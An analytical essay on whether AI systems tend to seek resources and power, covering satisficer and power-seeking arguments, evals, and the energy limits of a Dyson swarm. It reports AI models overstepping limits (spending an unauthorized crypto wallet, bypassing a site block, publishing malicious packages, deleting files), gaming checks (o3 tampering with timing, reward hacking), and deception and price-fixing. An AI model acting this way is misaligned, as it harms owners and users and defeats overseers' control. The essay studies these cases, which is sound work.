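Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a single simple goal could absorb unlimited resources. A superintelligence that wanted only to paint a particular car red could keep spending energy on becoming more certain that the car was red, and on defenses to stop anyone from ever painting it blue. The example calculation suggests that checking alone would usually take little energy, unless the system gave up nothing by using it. Defense is a better reason to expect large demands, because the system might have to prepare for opponents of unknown strength over an unlimited time. Yudkowsky and Soares also warn that a system could be satisfied with a few solar systems' worth of resources and still ruin the Earth, because it would start with the Earth's resources.

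### Would a satisficer build a maximizer?

A *satisficer* is an agent that aims for a good enough result, while a *maximizer* aims for the best one. Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximizer, so it may be less safe than it sounds. His satisficer aims only to bring its expected utility, the probability-weighted average over possible outcomes, up to a target. A maximizer with the same utility function never does worse by that measure, so becoming one is at least as good a way to reach the target. For a system that can rewrite itself, it may also be easier than carrying out a complicated plan.

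A commenter on Armstrong's post described a case in which a satisficer has to become a maximizer to meet its target. Sally wants an expected nine paperclips and goes on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and then ten if she refuses. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would wait for the ten and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets it.

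The result depends on what the satisficer's limit applies to. Armstrong's version limits the average, min(E[paperclips], 9), where E is the expected value. Another commenter suggested limiting the number in each outcome before taking the average, E[min(paperclips, 9)]. Sally would then value ten paperclips no more than nine. She would expect 8.5 whether or not she rewrote herself, so she would have no reason to do it. Limiting each outcome also makes absurd gambles almost worthless to the agent. A one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, for example, would satisfy Armstrong's agent because it averages out to ten.

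Armstrong agreed in the comments that even his satisficer would be content to remain a satisficer if it could meet its target forever. His argument mainly shows that a satisficer has no objection to creating a maximizer, which is dangerous if that is the easiest way to get a job done. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this in *Can we just make it lazy?* with a very lazy person who sees an easy way to create a hard-working mind to do all their work. But a satisficer that builds a separate system has to give it the right goal, which human developers cannot yet do reliably.

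In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that training a system to be lazy would make it only superficially lazy, and that this would not last as the system became superintelligent. Their main reason is that a plan to push the world in some direction is structurally simpler and more stable than a plan to push it a little, not too hard, and without building anything that pushes harder. They base this empirical prediction about what training tends to find on what they call a recurring lesson of research on the problem, and nobody can yet test it on a superintelligent system.

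### Agents within reach of near-absolute power

Yudkowsky remarks that people who seem to have no great ambitions have never had a credible offer of power over the world, so their modest lives reveal little about what they would do with it. Tarsney makes a similar point more precisely. He imagines an agent that moves through a tree of choices and chance events to one of a finite number of outcomes. The agent maximizes expected utility, and he draws its utility function at random. He assumes that no outcome is favored in advance, that any utility function is possible, and that the agent prefers some outcomes to others.

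If one branch of the tree offers every lottery that another does and some more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. The choice isn't certain, because the agent may have no use for the extra lotteries. Survival roughly fits this description, since an agent that survives can do nothing and get the same lottery as if it had been destroyed. Free information does too, since an agent can ignore it.

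When options involve tradeoffs, as real ones usually do, a branch that offers more of them may not attract more agents. In one of Tarsney's examples, the first branch leads to outcomes A, B and C with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The second lets the agent choose between two options, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Both options shift probability from A to B, so an agent prefers the second branch only if it prefers B to A, which is as likely as the reverse.

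Such tradeoffs keep Tarsney from ranking every pair of positions by power, but they matter much less if an agent could gain near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. That position is attractive whatever the agent wants, but whether the agent would try to reach it depends on its chance of success and on what it already has. Suppose success is worth 1 to the agent and failure 0. If it can expect 0.6 without seeking power, it will try once success is more than 60 percent likely. If it can expect 0.999, as a system that has almost certainly achieved a bounded goal might, it will try only if success is more than 99.9 percent likely. If failing would leave it only slightly worse off than not trying, it would try at much lower odds.

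Tarsney thinks the prediction may be weak in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people cannot hope for absolute power and seeking more power usually carries great risks. His analysis therefore gives more reason to worry about a system far more capable than everyone around it than about one with many equals. He writes that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent would tend to seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

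However, near-absolute power does not have to disempower anyone. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza. If each would accept whatever toppings another suggested, each has absolute power over the order. Agents come into conflict when they want different things and will not give way, as a system and a city might over the same electricity. An agent might also dislike seeking power for its own sake, whatever the power could be used for. Tarsney replies that someone who knows nothing about an agent's preferences has no reason to think it more likely to dislike power than to be drawn to it. But developers know something about their systems because they choose the training. Whether training can reliably produce a dislike of seeking power is an empirical question.

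### Understanding instructions and caring about them

Thorstad thinks training has already made AI systems less likely to pursue literal goals to extremes. He builds on an argument by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, which discusses two ways earlier AI systems went wrong. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, developers who wanted a program to finish the race rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly instead. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys in levels with many chests and few keys. When they moved it to levels with many keys and few chests, it still opened chests but also collected keys for their own sake.

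The keys are a simple example of a resource that became a final goal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that an agent that confuses means and ends in this way might come to want power for its own sake. Finishing a task would then give it no reason to stop acquiring more power.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that *language agents*, programs that repeatedly call on a language model to plan and act, largely avoid both problems. A language agent stores its goals as ordinary sentences, and can tell from such a sentence that the keys are there to open the chests. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this should lower estimates of the risk of catastrophically losing control of human-level AI by about a factor of ten. They calculate that Carlsmith's estimates imply a risk of roughly 10 percent if such AI is built, which would fall to about 1 percent. Thorstad likewise sees no reason to assume that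 a superintelligence would need its instructions as a crude formula. When he suggested to GPT-4o that it collect keys and ignore the chests, it replied that this would defeat the purpose of the game.

The usual reply is that a system can understand what people want and still not care. The discussion of the online post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* includes a summary of this dispute. Critics say that language models turned out to grasp common sense quite easily, so MIRI's researchers should be less worried. Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger answer that they had always thought the hard part was getting an AI to care about human values, not getting it to understand them.

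*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI testing organization METR, gives some evidence for this distinction. In one test, METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program. The model instead found and returned the answer that the scoring software had already computed, and interfered with the measurement of its running time. METR then asked it ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, and each time it answered no. On another task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. It also cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when METR presented the task as helping scientists do research with real consequences.

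These results count against Thorstad's inference from what a model understands to how it will behave, but they are not evidence of misalignment on the scale he is asking about. On one large set of tasks, METR found cheating in only 0.7 percent of runs, though it may have missed some, and it described the cheating it had seen as relatively benign. It also thought models might treat such tests as games that allow unconventional solutions. In Thorstad's terms, o3 gave the user's wishes too little weight compared with a high score, but the stakes were small. METR also warns that penalizing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating could teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses, so a model that cheats less in tests may not give users' wishes any more weight.

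## What AI systems have done so far when more resources would help

The resource argument is about AI systems that use money, passwords, computers or access that nobody gave them, or that damage something valuable while doing an ordinary job. AI systems did both in 2026, mostly while companies were training or testing them. By contrast, o3 took nothing that belonged to anyone else when it cheated on a speed test.

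Such behavior can have several causes. The system may have an instrumental goal of gaining the resource. It may just be very persistent and try whatever might get it past an obstacle. It may be imitating behavior from its training text. Or the designers of a test may have made the bad action the obvious choice.

An instrumental goal is hard to tell apart from persistence, because a system that takes a password to finish a job is using the password as a means to an end. For the resource argument, a system's behavior when its task is going well matters most. A system with a general tendency to gather resources would take things it did not yet need and keep them for later, while a merely persistent one takes things only when it is stuck.

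### What models write in tests

Experiments can show how often a model responds in a certain way, which a list of incidents cannot. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) introduced InstrumentalEval, a test with 76 tasks on six themes: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, self-replication, hiding unwanted behavior, appearing aligned for strategic reasons, and deception. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how strongly it expresses reasoning of this kind. The *instrumental rate* is the share of answers that score at least 0.5.

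Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used the test to find out whether reinforcement learning makes such answers more common. If the instrumental convergence thesis applies to language models, one might expect it to, since this stage of training directly rewards success. They gave the tasks to 16 versions of a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, that its developers had saved at successive points in training. Five of the results show the pattern:

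| Point in training | Instrumental answers out of 76 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| After learning from worked examples | 19 | 25% |
| After learning to prefer better answers to worse ones | 29 | 38% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 35 | 46% |
| Step 800 of reinforcement learning | 17 | 22% |
| Final version | 9 | 12% |

The rate rose early and then fell to less than half of where it began. In a preliminary test of a larger version of the model, it fell from 36 to 22 percent between the first and last of these points. More reinforcement learning therefore does not always produce more instrumental reasoning. But the rewards here came from automatic checks on work such as mathematical answers and computer programs, where a model gains nothing by acquiring money or copying itself. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that this training may narrow a model's behavior around the reasoning that earns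 rewards. Training an agent to run a business or search the internet might have a different effect.

The peak is also the least certain of these figures. Alparslan and colleagues had two models judge the answers, and at step 200 the two agreed on only 55 percent of them, when random guessing would produce 50 percent agreement. The judges agreed on 88 percent of the final version's answers.

The rate also depends heavily on what the prompt asks for. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added a short passage to the end of each task given to Qwen3-30B Instruct. The rate was 82 percent when the passage encouraged instrumental behavior and 3 percent when it discouraged it. A model that changes this much may just be following instructions, so neither figure shows what it would do without such a passage. The result is encouraging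 for developers who write careful instructions, though users may write careless ones. Wording does not seem to explain the rise and fall in OLMo-3, however. Alparslan and colleagues labeled the tasks by whether they used harmful language, promised some social good or presented people as an obstacle, and these features together explained only about 15 percent of the variation in scores.

InstrumentalEval is a weak test of resource acquisition. None of its six themes is specifically about money, energy or computing power, although hacking and self-copying come close. It also scores only what a model writes, such as a description of copying itself to another computer, and not whether the model actually acquires any resources.

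### Giving a model a more important goal

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tested whether a model is more likely to cause harm when the goal it is protecting is more important. Their model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, had to either do something harmful to preserve a goal or refuse and lose it. They first asked the model to compare goals in pairs and say which would be worse to lose, and then to compare harms in the same way. They used its answers to score each goal's importance and each harm's severity, and used those scores to predict the model's choices when preserving a goal required a harm.

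A simple sum explained more than half of the variation in conflicts they had not used to fit it:

log-odds of choosing harm = a + b × (importance of the goal) − c × (severity of the harm)

The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p / (1 − p), and they are zero when harm and refusal are equally likely. In an invented example, a model with log-odds of −2 chooses harm about 12 percent of the time. If a more important goal adds 2 to the log-odds, the share rises to 50 percent, and if it adds 4, to 88 percent.

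In such a sum, a sufficiently important goal can outweigh any harm. This resembles what Thorstad calls rapid swamping, in which the value of one goal overwhelms everything else. The resemblance has limits, since the sum leaves much of the variation unexplained and Jaipersaud and Creager tested one fairly old model on a fixed list of goals. Still, it is a reason not to tell an AI agent that its task matters more than anything else.

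They also presented the same conflicts in more realistic ways. Surrounding a conflict with a fictional story moved the model toward refusal. Having it act through a software tool, instead of describing what it would do, made harmful actions more common. Making it discover the conflict for itself, by reading through a simulated mailbox, made them rarer. To explain such differences, Jaipersaud and Creager split the rate into two parts:

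share of runs with a harmful action = share that reach a decision × share of those decisions that are harmful

A model that takes the harmful action in 4 runs out of 100 might have faced the choice every time and refused 96 times, or it might have got far enough to face the choice only 8 times and chosen harm in 4 of them. In the simulated office, the low rates came mostly from runs in which the model never reached a decision. A more capable model might reach one more often, and would then do more harm even if its preferences were the same.

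### Taking things to finish a task

On September 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a system for disclosing cases where the company's models misbehave, along with six reports. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counts 19 cases by October 16, most of them from May or June.

In one of these cases, on June 26, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family came across a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it, and made a payment from it to complete its test task. The model's written reasoning contains a question about whether it had permission, followed by the observation that the funds "could be stolen anytime" and the conclusion that they were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI did not discover the payment until September.

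In another case, an internal OpenAI model, which the company describes as highly persistent, downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission after the site blocked its request. This model, too, repeatedly questioned in writing whether its actions were ethical, but went ahead. A third model changed an organization's live systems while looking up public data.

*OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used public information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. OpenAI found no sign that they had used the commission's credentials (passwords and keys that give access to a system) or obtained its non-public data. Transluce, a research lab, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried a simple hack on a Department of Education website, which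 failed.

Models from other companies have behaved similarly. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), by two researchers at Georgetown University, analyzes 18 incidents from OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In July the institute ran 122 tests with real internet access, using agents built on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In 10 of the tests, or about 8 percent, the agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions. Among other things, they invented identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code, which the maintainer refused.

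Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models reached real systems during security exercises, where the task is to break into a practice target. In one of them, a model published a malicious software package that 15 computers installed. The test design may explain part of this, because Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, and a model that accepts this has some reason to treat whatever it reaches as part of the exercise. That excuse does not apply to the wallet, because the model wrote down its doubts about whether it was allowed to use the money.

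Lemieux and Abouzeid find that in all three groups of incidents they examine most closely, an agent had a goal, the permitted way of reaching it was blocked, and an improper way was available. They borrow this pattern from the sociologist Robert Merton, who used it to explain why people break rules when a society prizes success but gives them no legitimate way to achieve it. The pattern requires no assumptions about what goes on inside the agent. It also fits persistence better than a general appetite for resources, because the agents took things when they were stuck. Forlini describes one payment from the wallet, not an attempt to build up funds.

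Training may have taught the models this persistence. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist whom Forlini quotes, thinks OpenAI's training rewarded successful cheating, because a scoring program that misses a cheat still rewards it, which makes the model more likely to cheat again. The hospital case gives this some support, since the AI model that graded the research task marked some answers correct and others wrong, and did not consistently object to how the agent had obtained the data. If Bengio is right, the problem could get worse even if no system has a general goal of acquiring resources. A system repeatedly rewarded for using other people's passwords could also start looking for passwords before it gets stuck, which would be much closer to what Omohundro had in mind.

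### The ROME case

ROME, an AI agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, may have taken a resource that its task did not call for. It reportedly diverted some of its training hardware to mining cryptocurrency. *Let It Flow* (2025), Alibaba's technical report on ROME, describes training the agent on tasks by reinforcement learning inside sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to keep its actions from affecting anything else.

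Of the cases here, this one most resembles Omohundro's chess robot, which seeks money because money is useful for so much else. Mining turns computing power into money, which few programming exercises require. But it would show an instrumental goal only if the model had some use for the money. Imitation is a serious alternative explanation, since hackers often install mining software on servers they break into, and many accounts online describe how they do it. An agent that tries many commands during training could also stumble on mining without any plan. To test these explanations, researchers could check whether such an agent mines more often when money would help with its task. If it mined equally often either way, that would be evidence against an instrumental goal.

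### Damage in passing

Some AI systems have caused harm without gaining anything from it. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) summarizes reports from several developers that the model deleted their files and entire working databases without permission. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, describes a photographer in Greece who asked an agent to sort some files and lost all of them.

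These cases show that an AI system can do serious damage on an ordinary job with no hostile aim. They are weaker evidence for the resource argument than they might appear, because the agent that deleted the photographer's files failed at its task of sorting them. Better systems should make fewer mistakes of this type, whereas the system in the opening case ruins the planet by doing its job extremely well.

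A simulated business comes closer to that case. Cohesity's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) recounts a test by the company Andon Labs in which models ran a vending-machine business for a simulated year. They were scored on their final bank balance, which made the goal open-ended. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 set a record, but it also joined price-fixing cartels with competing models and increasingly failed to answer customers' refund requests as the year went on. Neglecting other people was profitable here, so a more capable system might do more of it. However, the model had been assigned to make money and did not take up that goal by itself, and the customers were not real. A model may well treat such a business as a game, as METR thought models might do with its own tests.

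### How common such behavior is

Neither the companies' disclosures nor the experiments show reliably how often such behavior occurs in everyday use. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* excludes tests designed to provoke misbehavior, which removes one source of exaggeration. Of its 24 incidents, all from public documents, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models, perhaps only because Anthropic publishes more than other companies. METR also notes that the public accounts are often hard to interpret because they contain so little information.

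In a report on its model Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that certain violations occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs it monitored, and that they served the user's task rather than an independent goal of the model. It also reports that an outside tester saw the model leave its test environment and read files outside it, which Anthropic rates as a minor incident. At a rate of 0.01 percent, a billion outputs would contain 100,000 violations. This rate is not directly comparable with the UK institute's 8 percent, because Anthropic counts outputs and the institute counts test runs. A single run can contain hundreds of outputs, and one bad action is enough to count the whole run.

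The known incidents may not be representative. Companies investigate and publish striking cases, which makes misbehavior look more typical than it is, but they also miss some cases. In October, OpenAI added four cases from June, three of which it had not known about until August or September.

### Do the cases show instrumental convergence?

Several writers think that people read too much into such evidence. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. The ape research relied heavily on anecdotes and tended to attribute human traits to animals. The comparison applies to the wallet case, where readers may take the model's written reasoning as a sign that it had a conscience and overrode it. The reasoning may also be the kind of text people produce when they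 talk themselves into something.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry points out that there is no evidence that the agent behind an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, resisted being shut down. The attack ended once the company's security team stepped in. Boudry contrasts this with animals, whose drive to survive does not depend on any particular task. But Bostrom's thesis requires only that a system protect itself when doing so would help with its task. The absence of resistance could mean that the agent had no such tendency, or that it had no opportunity to act on it.

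In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, the blogger Arepo (2026) argues that the idea is too vague to have predicted anything, and that even on its best interpretation it is a poor guide to how AI systems behave. For resources, the idea can be made precise enough to test. It predicts that a system will take more when more would help, even if nothing is in its way. The documented cases support this prediction when the system faces an obstacle but, with the possible exception of ROME, not when it doesn't.

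If imitation is the main cause, that is only partly reassuring. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that models trained on human text should be expected to absorb human goals, including self-preservation and the pursuit of power, along with human skills. But a model that imitates people might also observe the limits that most people do, such as not robbing banks to get money. In *Misguided power-seeking*, Taylor (2026) describes a different danger. Training could make a model seek power for its own sake, and the model could be excellent at hacking but bad at judging whether its plan could succeed. It might then do great damage in a hopeless bid for power. This could happen earlier than a takeover by a system that waits until it can win, but people would have a better chance of stopping it.

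### The distance to a planetary scale

These systems took passwords, data, a payment and access to other computers, and ROME reportedly took computing time. None of them tried to take over or build a power station. Groups of agents have done more, as in the Hugging Face attack and the hijacking of a German wiki that Fortune (2026) reported, but they did not try to acquire energy either.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025, looking for evidence of eight properties that could lead to a loss of human control. Three people rated how well each study measured what it set out to measure, how fully it covered the property, and whether its results would carry over to the real world. Overall, the reviewers judged loss of control "weakly plausible". They judged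 the evidence for autonomous replication, in which a system copies itself to other computers, only "speculative", because the two available studies pointed in opposite directions. These labels describe the quality of the evidence, not probabilities. No study rated well on whether its results would carry over to real use, and researchers may never be able to responsibly run realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities.

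Resource acquisition was not among the eight properties, so even this review offers little evidence about how much a system would take. A server with eight advanced AI chips draws about 10 kilowatts, so a system that gained control of a thousand such servers would control about 10 megawatts. Humanity uses roughly 20 terawatts, about two million times as much.

A system that could keep using its resources to double them would grow by a factor of two million in only about 21 doublings, which is why MIRI expects self-replicating machinery to matter so much. The documented systems did something similar on a very small scale when they used one form of access to get another, but they applied what they gained to the task they were doing. To go further, a system would have to repeatedly turn stolen computing time into more computers and electricity, and each round would require chips and power stations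 that somebody has to manufacture, install and connect.

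## How much energy could be captured, and what sparing the Earth would cost

The available energy limits how many times a system could double its computers and power stations, and how long each doubling takes determines how soon it could reach that limit.

### From data centers to the whole Sun

Data centers used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts (billion watts), according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA). That was about 1.5 percent of the 31,779 terawatt-hours generated worldwide that year, a total given by Van der Leun (2026) in *World electricity supply and demand*. AI accounts for only part of data centers' use, since they also handle email, video and other computing, but its part is growing fastest. Electricity use grew 17 percent in 2025 for all data centers and 3 percent overall, according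 to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. For AI-focused data centers it grew 50 percent, according to the energy news site Enlit.

Humanity's total energy use also includes fuel for heating, transport and industry, and comes to about 20 terawatts (trillion watts). Far more arrives from the Sun:

| Use or source | Power in watts | Doublings from present world energy use |
|---|---|---|
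| All data centers in 2025 | 5.5 × 10¹⁰ | 8.5 below |
| All human energy use | 2 × 10¹³ | 0 |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.74 × 10¹⁷ | 13 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 44 |

The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so 31 of the 44 doublings would require more sunlight than reaches the planet.

The deuterium in seawater is another very large supply of energy. Deuterium is a heavy form of hydrogen that a fusion reactor could use as fuel. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, estimate that fusing all of it would release 1.58 × 10³¹ joules, more than twenty million times the energy in the remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium. That would meet the world's present energy use for 25 billion years, but the Sun gives off the same amount in less than twelve hours. Fusion could in principle let a system use more power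 on the Earth than sunlight supplies, although how fast the planet can shed heat would still limit that use.

### How long the climb would take

The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev calculated in 1964 that a civilization whose energy use grew by 1 percent a year would need the Sun's whole output after 3,200 years. Nachtrieb and Smith repeat the exercise with faster growth. If energy use grows at a constant rate r, the number of years it takes to reach a given level is

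t = k / r

where k is the natural logarithm of that level divided by the present one. Sunlight reaching the Earth is about 8,700 times present energy use, which makes k about 9.1. At r = 0.15, a doubling every 4.6 years, energy use would match it in 60 years.

Nachtrieb and Smith chose 15 percent because that is roughly how fast they found AI's electricity use to be growing. In their main tables, however, they apply it to all the energy that humanity uses, and data centers account for less than 0.3 percent of that. Total energy use has grown by only about 2.1 percent a year since 1964. Starting from data centers' own 55 gigawatts gives later dates:

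| Level | All energy use grows at 2.1% | All energy use grows at 15% | Data centers alone grow at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present world energy use | already reached | already reached | 39 years |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 424 years | 60 years | 100 years |
| The Sun's whole output | 1,430 years | 204 years | 243 years |

The correction adds 39 years to each date, the time data centers would take to grow to the size of today's whole energy system. Nachtrieb and Smith also ran a separate simulation in which AI's energy use grows at 15 percent and everything else at 2 percent. In that simulation, solar panels cover the Earth's surface by about 2100 and the deuterium runs out around 2200.

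Even 55 gigawatts is too high a starting point for AI alone. Nachtrieb and Smith attribute 1.5 percent of world electricity in 2024 to AI, but IEA's *Energy demand from AI* gives that figure for all data centers. If AI used half of that electricity, the dates would be only one doubling, or 4.6 years, later. Errors in the estimated energy supply matter just as little, since even a second Sun would delay the dates by only one doubling.

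The growth rate matters much more. At 50 percent a year, data centers' energy use would take 37 years instead of 100 to match the Earth's sunlight. Nobody has good grounds for projecting either rate that far. The IEA expects data centers to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, implying growth of about 14 percent a year until then. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) shows that the agency was still warning of a doubling in November. That supports the assumed rate for five years, but the calculation applies it for a century or more.

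Nachtrieb and Smith name several things that might slow growth sooner, including electricity prices, more efficient hardware and a shortage of training data. Efficiency has not slowed growth yet. The power needed for each AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, according to Enlit, but total demand has risen.

AI might also speed up the whole economy, which would make it less of a mistake to apply a high growth rate to all energy use. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give about even odds that widespread automation will make world output grow by more than 30 percent a year by the end of the century. If energy use also grew by 30 percent a year, it would match the Earth's sunlight in 35 years and the Sun's output in 117. But they warn against high confidence in such growth, partly because land, energy and capital are hard to accumulate quickly. Energy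 use could also grow more slowly than output.

### A swarm made from Mercury

A factory that builds copies of itself might grow much faster than an economy. The best-known calculation is in *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which examines how easily a civilization could send probes to other galaxies. To power the launch, Armstrong and Sandberg proposed using material from Mercury to build a *Dyson swarm*, a hypothetical cloud of solar collectors that would orbit the Sun and capture much of its light.

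Solar panels on Mercury would power machines that mine the planet and throw the material into space. Factories there would turn it into mirrors and generators, which would beam energy back to Mercury to run more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg made five assumptions:

- The project starts with one square kilometer of solar panels on the surface.
- A third of the sunlight that the collectors catch becomes usable power at Mercury.
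- A tenth of that power goes into launching material.
- Processing the material and placing the collectors in orbit takes five years.
- Half of the planet's material is suitable.

The swarm would grow so fast because, by a rough calculation, each square kilometer of collectors could power the launch of enough material in five years to make nearly 700 more. One square kilometer at Mercury's distance receives about 9 gigawatts of sunlight, which leaves 0.3 gigawatts for launching. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 megajoules, so the machines could launch some 5 million tonnes in that time. Half of that would go into new collectors, at the 3.9 kilograms per square meter that Armstrong and Sandberg allow. About six rounds of this growth would be enough to surround the Sun.

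Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the machines would take 31 years and 85 days to dismantle Mercury, removing most of the mass in the last four years. The collecting area would double about every seven months on average. In the formula t = k/r, that corresponds to an r of about 1.2, eight times the rate that Nachtrieb and Smith use for AI.

### Reasons for doubt

The 31 years begin only when the first panels and a fully automated mining industry are working on Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg treat AI and self-replicating machines as technologies that people could plausibly have "over the next few millennia". In a talk, Armstrong guessed that the whole world could put the first square kilometer of panels in place in about 15 years if it wanted to. But the machines would also have to make their own replacements, including electronics, from Mercury's rock, and no existing factory can do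 anything similar.

Armstrong and Sandberg argue that the details hardly matter as long as each round of building makes a larger one possible. They are right about the mathematics, but the length of a round greatly affects how long the project takes. If processing took fifty years instead of five, the project would take two or three centuries. They cite a 1980 design for a self-replicating space probe that would have needed 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it gathered fuel slowly.

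Materials are a smaller problem. The swarm would be mainly iron, and most of Mercury's iron is in the core, so Armstrong and Sandberg concede that the first collectors might have to use less iron. They also wonder how the machines would cool the core as they dug into it.

A blog post, *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, raises a more serious difficulty. Toward the end of the plan, a significant fraction of the Sun's power would go to Mercury, and the planet could shed the resulting heat only by radiating it. If Mercury received the Sun's full power, its surface would reach about 97,000 kelvin, but the most heat-resistant material known melts at about 4,000. Assuming the planet had to radiate as much energy as went into lifting material, removing all of Mercury would take about 53 years if the launch machinery could work at 4,000 kelvin, about 850 years at 2,000 kelvin, and about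 13,600 years at 1,000 kelvin.

The best way around this, which the post also suggests, is to build lighter collectors. A swarm that needed only 1 percent of Mercury would take about 1.7 percent of the energy to launch, which would cut the time from 850 years to 14. Its collectors would have to weigh about 39 grams per square meter. Armstrong and Sandberg already envisaged a film a thousandth of a millimeter thick, stretched over stiffer struts, and an iron film that thin weighs about 8 grams per square meter. The heat problem is therefore a strong objection to dismantling the whole planet in 31 years, but a much weaker one to building a swarm within a century or so. It is still more uncertain whether anything could run the necessary factories.

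### The price of the Earth's sunlight

A complete swarm would take the sunlight that crops and forests need, unless its builder left a gap. People who expect superintelligence to be harmless sometimes argue that it would leave one, because the solar system is so large that it would not miss the Earth's share. Yudkowsky wrote *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* in response. Leaving a gap for the Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, which he compares to asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman with $170 billion, for $77.

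Arnault could easily afford it, but being able to afford something is not a reason to buy it. As in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, a system with no interest in anything on the Earth would lose a little energy by leaving the gap and gain nothing it valued. Yudkowsky's argument refutes the claim that size alone would protect people, but it does not show that a system would be indifferent, and he doesn't claim that it does.

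Even an unfinished swarm could block most of the Earth's sunlight. If it caught 90 percent of the Sun's light and its gaps were scattered at random, the Earth would get about a tenth of its usual sunlight. The Earth would keep all its sunlight only if the builder designed the swarm to let it through.

Keeping the Earth in sunlight could mean giving up considerably more light than Yudkowsky estimated, because he counts only the light that hits the Earth. Every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit, so collectors would constantly pass through the band where they could shade some point on the Earth's path. The simplest safe rule would be for each collector to turn edge-on to the Sun whenever it entered that band. If the Sun were a point of light, the band would cover about 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere around it, and the collectors would give up more than 90,000 times as much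 light as he estimated. The same share of Arnault's fortune is about $7 million.

However, the Sun is much wider than the Earth. For people to see its whole disc past a swarm at Mercury's distance, the band would have to be about 860,000 kilometers wide and would cover 0.7 percent of the sphere. Arnault's bill would then be more than $1 billion. A cleverer design would give up less sunlight. Collectors could turn aside only when the Earth was in line with them, and others farther out could catch the light that passed through the gap and missed the Earth. Yudkowsky's figure is a minimum, and a builder would have to make some effort to get near it.

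### Would a slight concern for people be enough?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, accepts that an indifferent system would not leave a gap for the Earth, but doubts that a misaligned system would be completely indifferent. He argues that because sparing the Earth would require giving up so little, even a very slight concern for the wishes of weaker beings that already exist could lead a system to do it. The researcher Carl Shulman has said he agrees with nearly all of this.

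Suppose a system values each unit of energy equally, and values the Earth's survival as much as some fraction w of the Sun's output. It will leave the gap if w is larger than the fraction of the output it would give up by doing so. One part in a billion would be about twice Yudkowsky's minimum. One part in a trillion, a figure that has come up in the online debate, would be about 450 times too small. It could still be enough if the system expected to spread to other stars. The Milky Way has about 250 billion of them, and if all were like the Sun, a trillionth of their combined output would be a quarter of the Sun's.

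Some of Yudkowsky's readers thought Arnault was a poor example because he has given roughly $100 million to charity. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that very little of it went to any particular stranger. But humanity's position would differ from a stranger's because people would have built the system. They would be in its way from the start, so it would have to do something about them, and they would be asking to keep something they already had.

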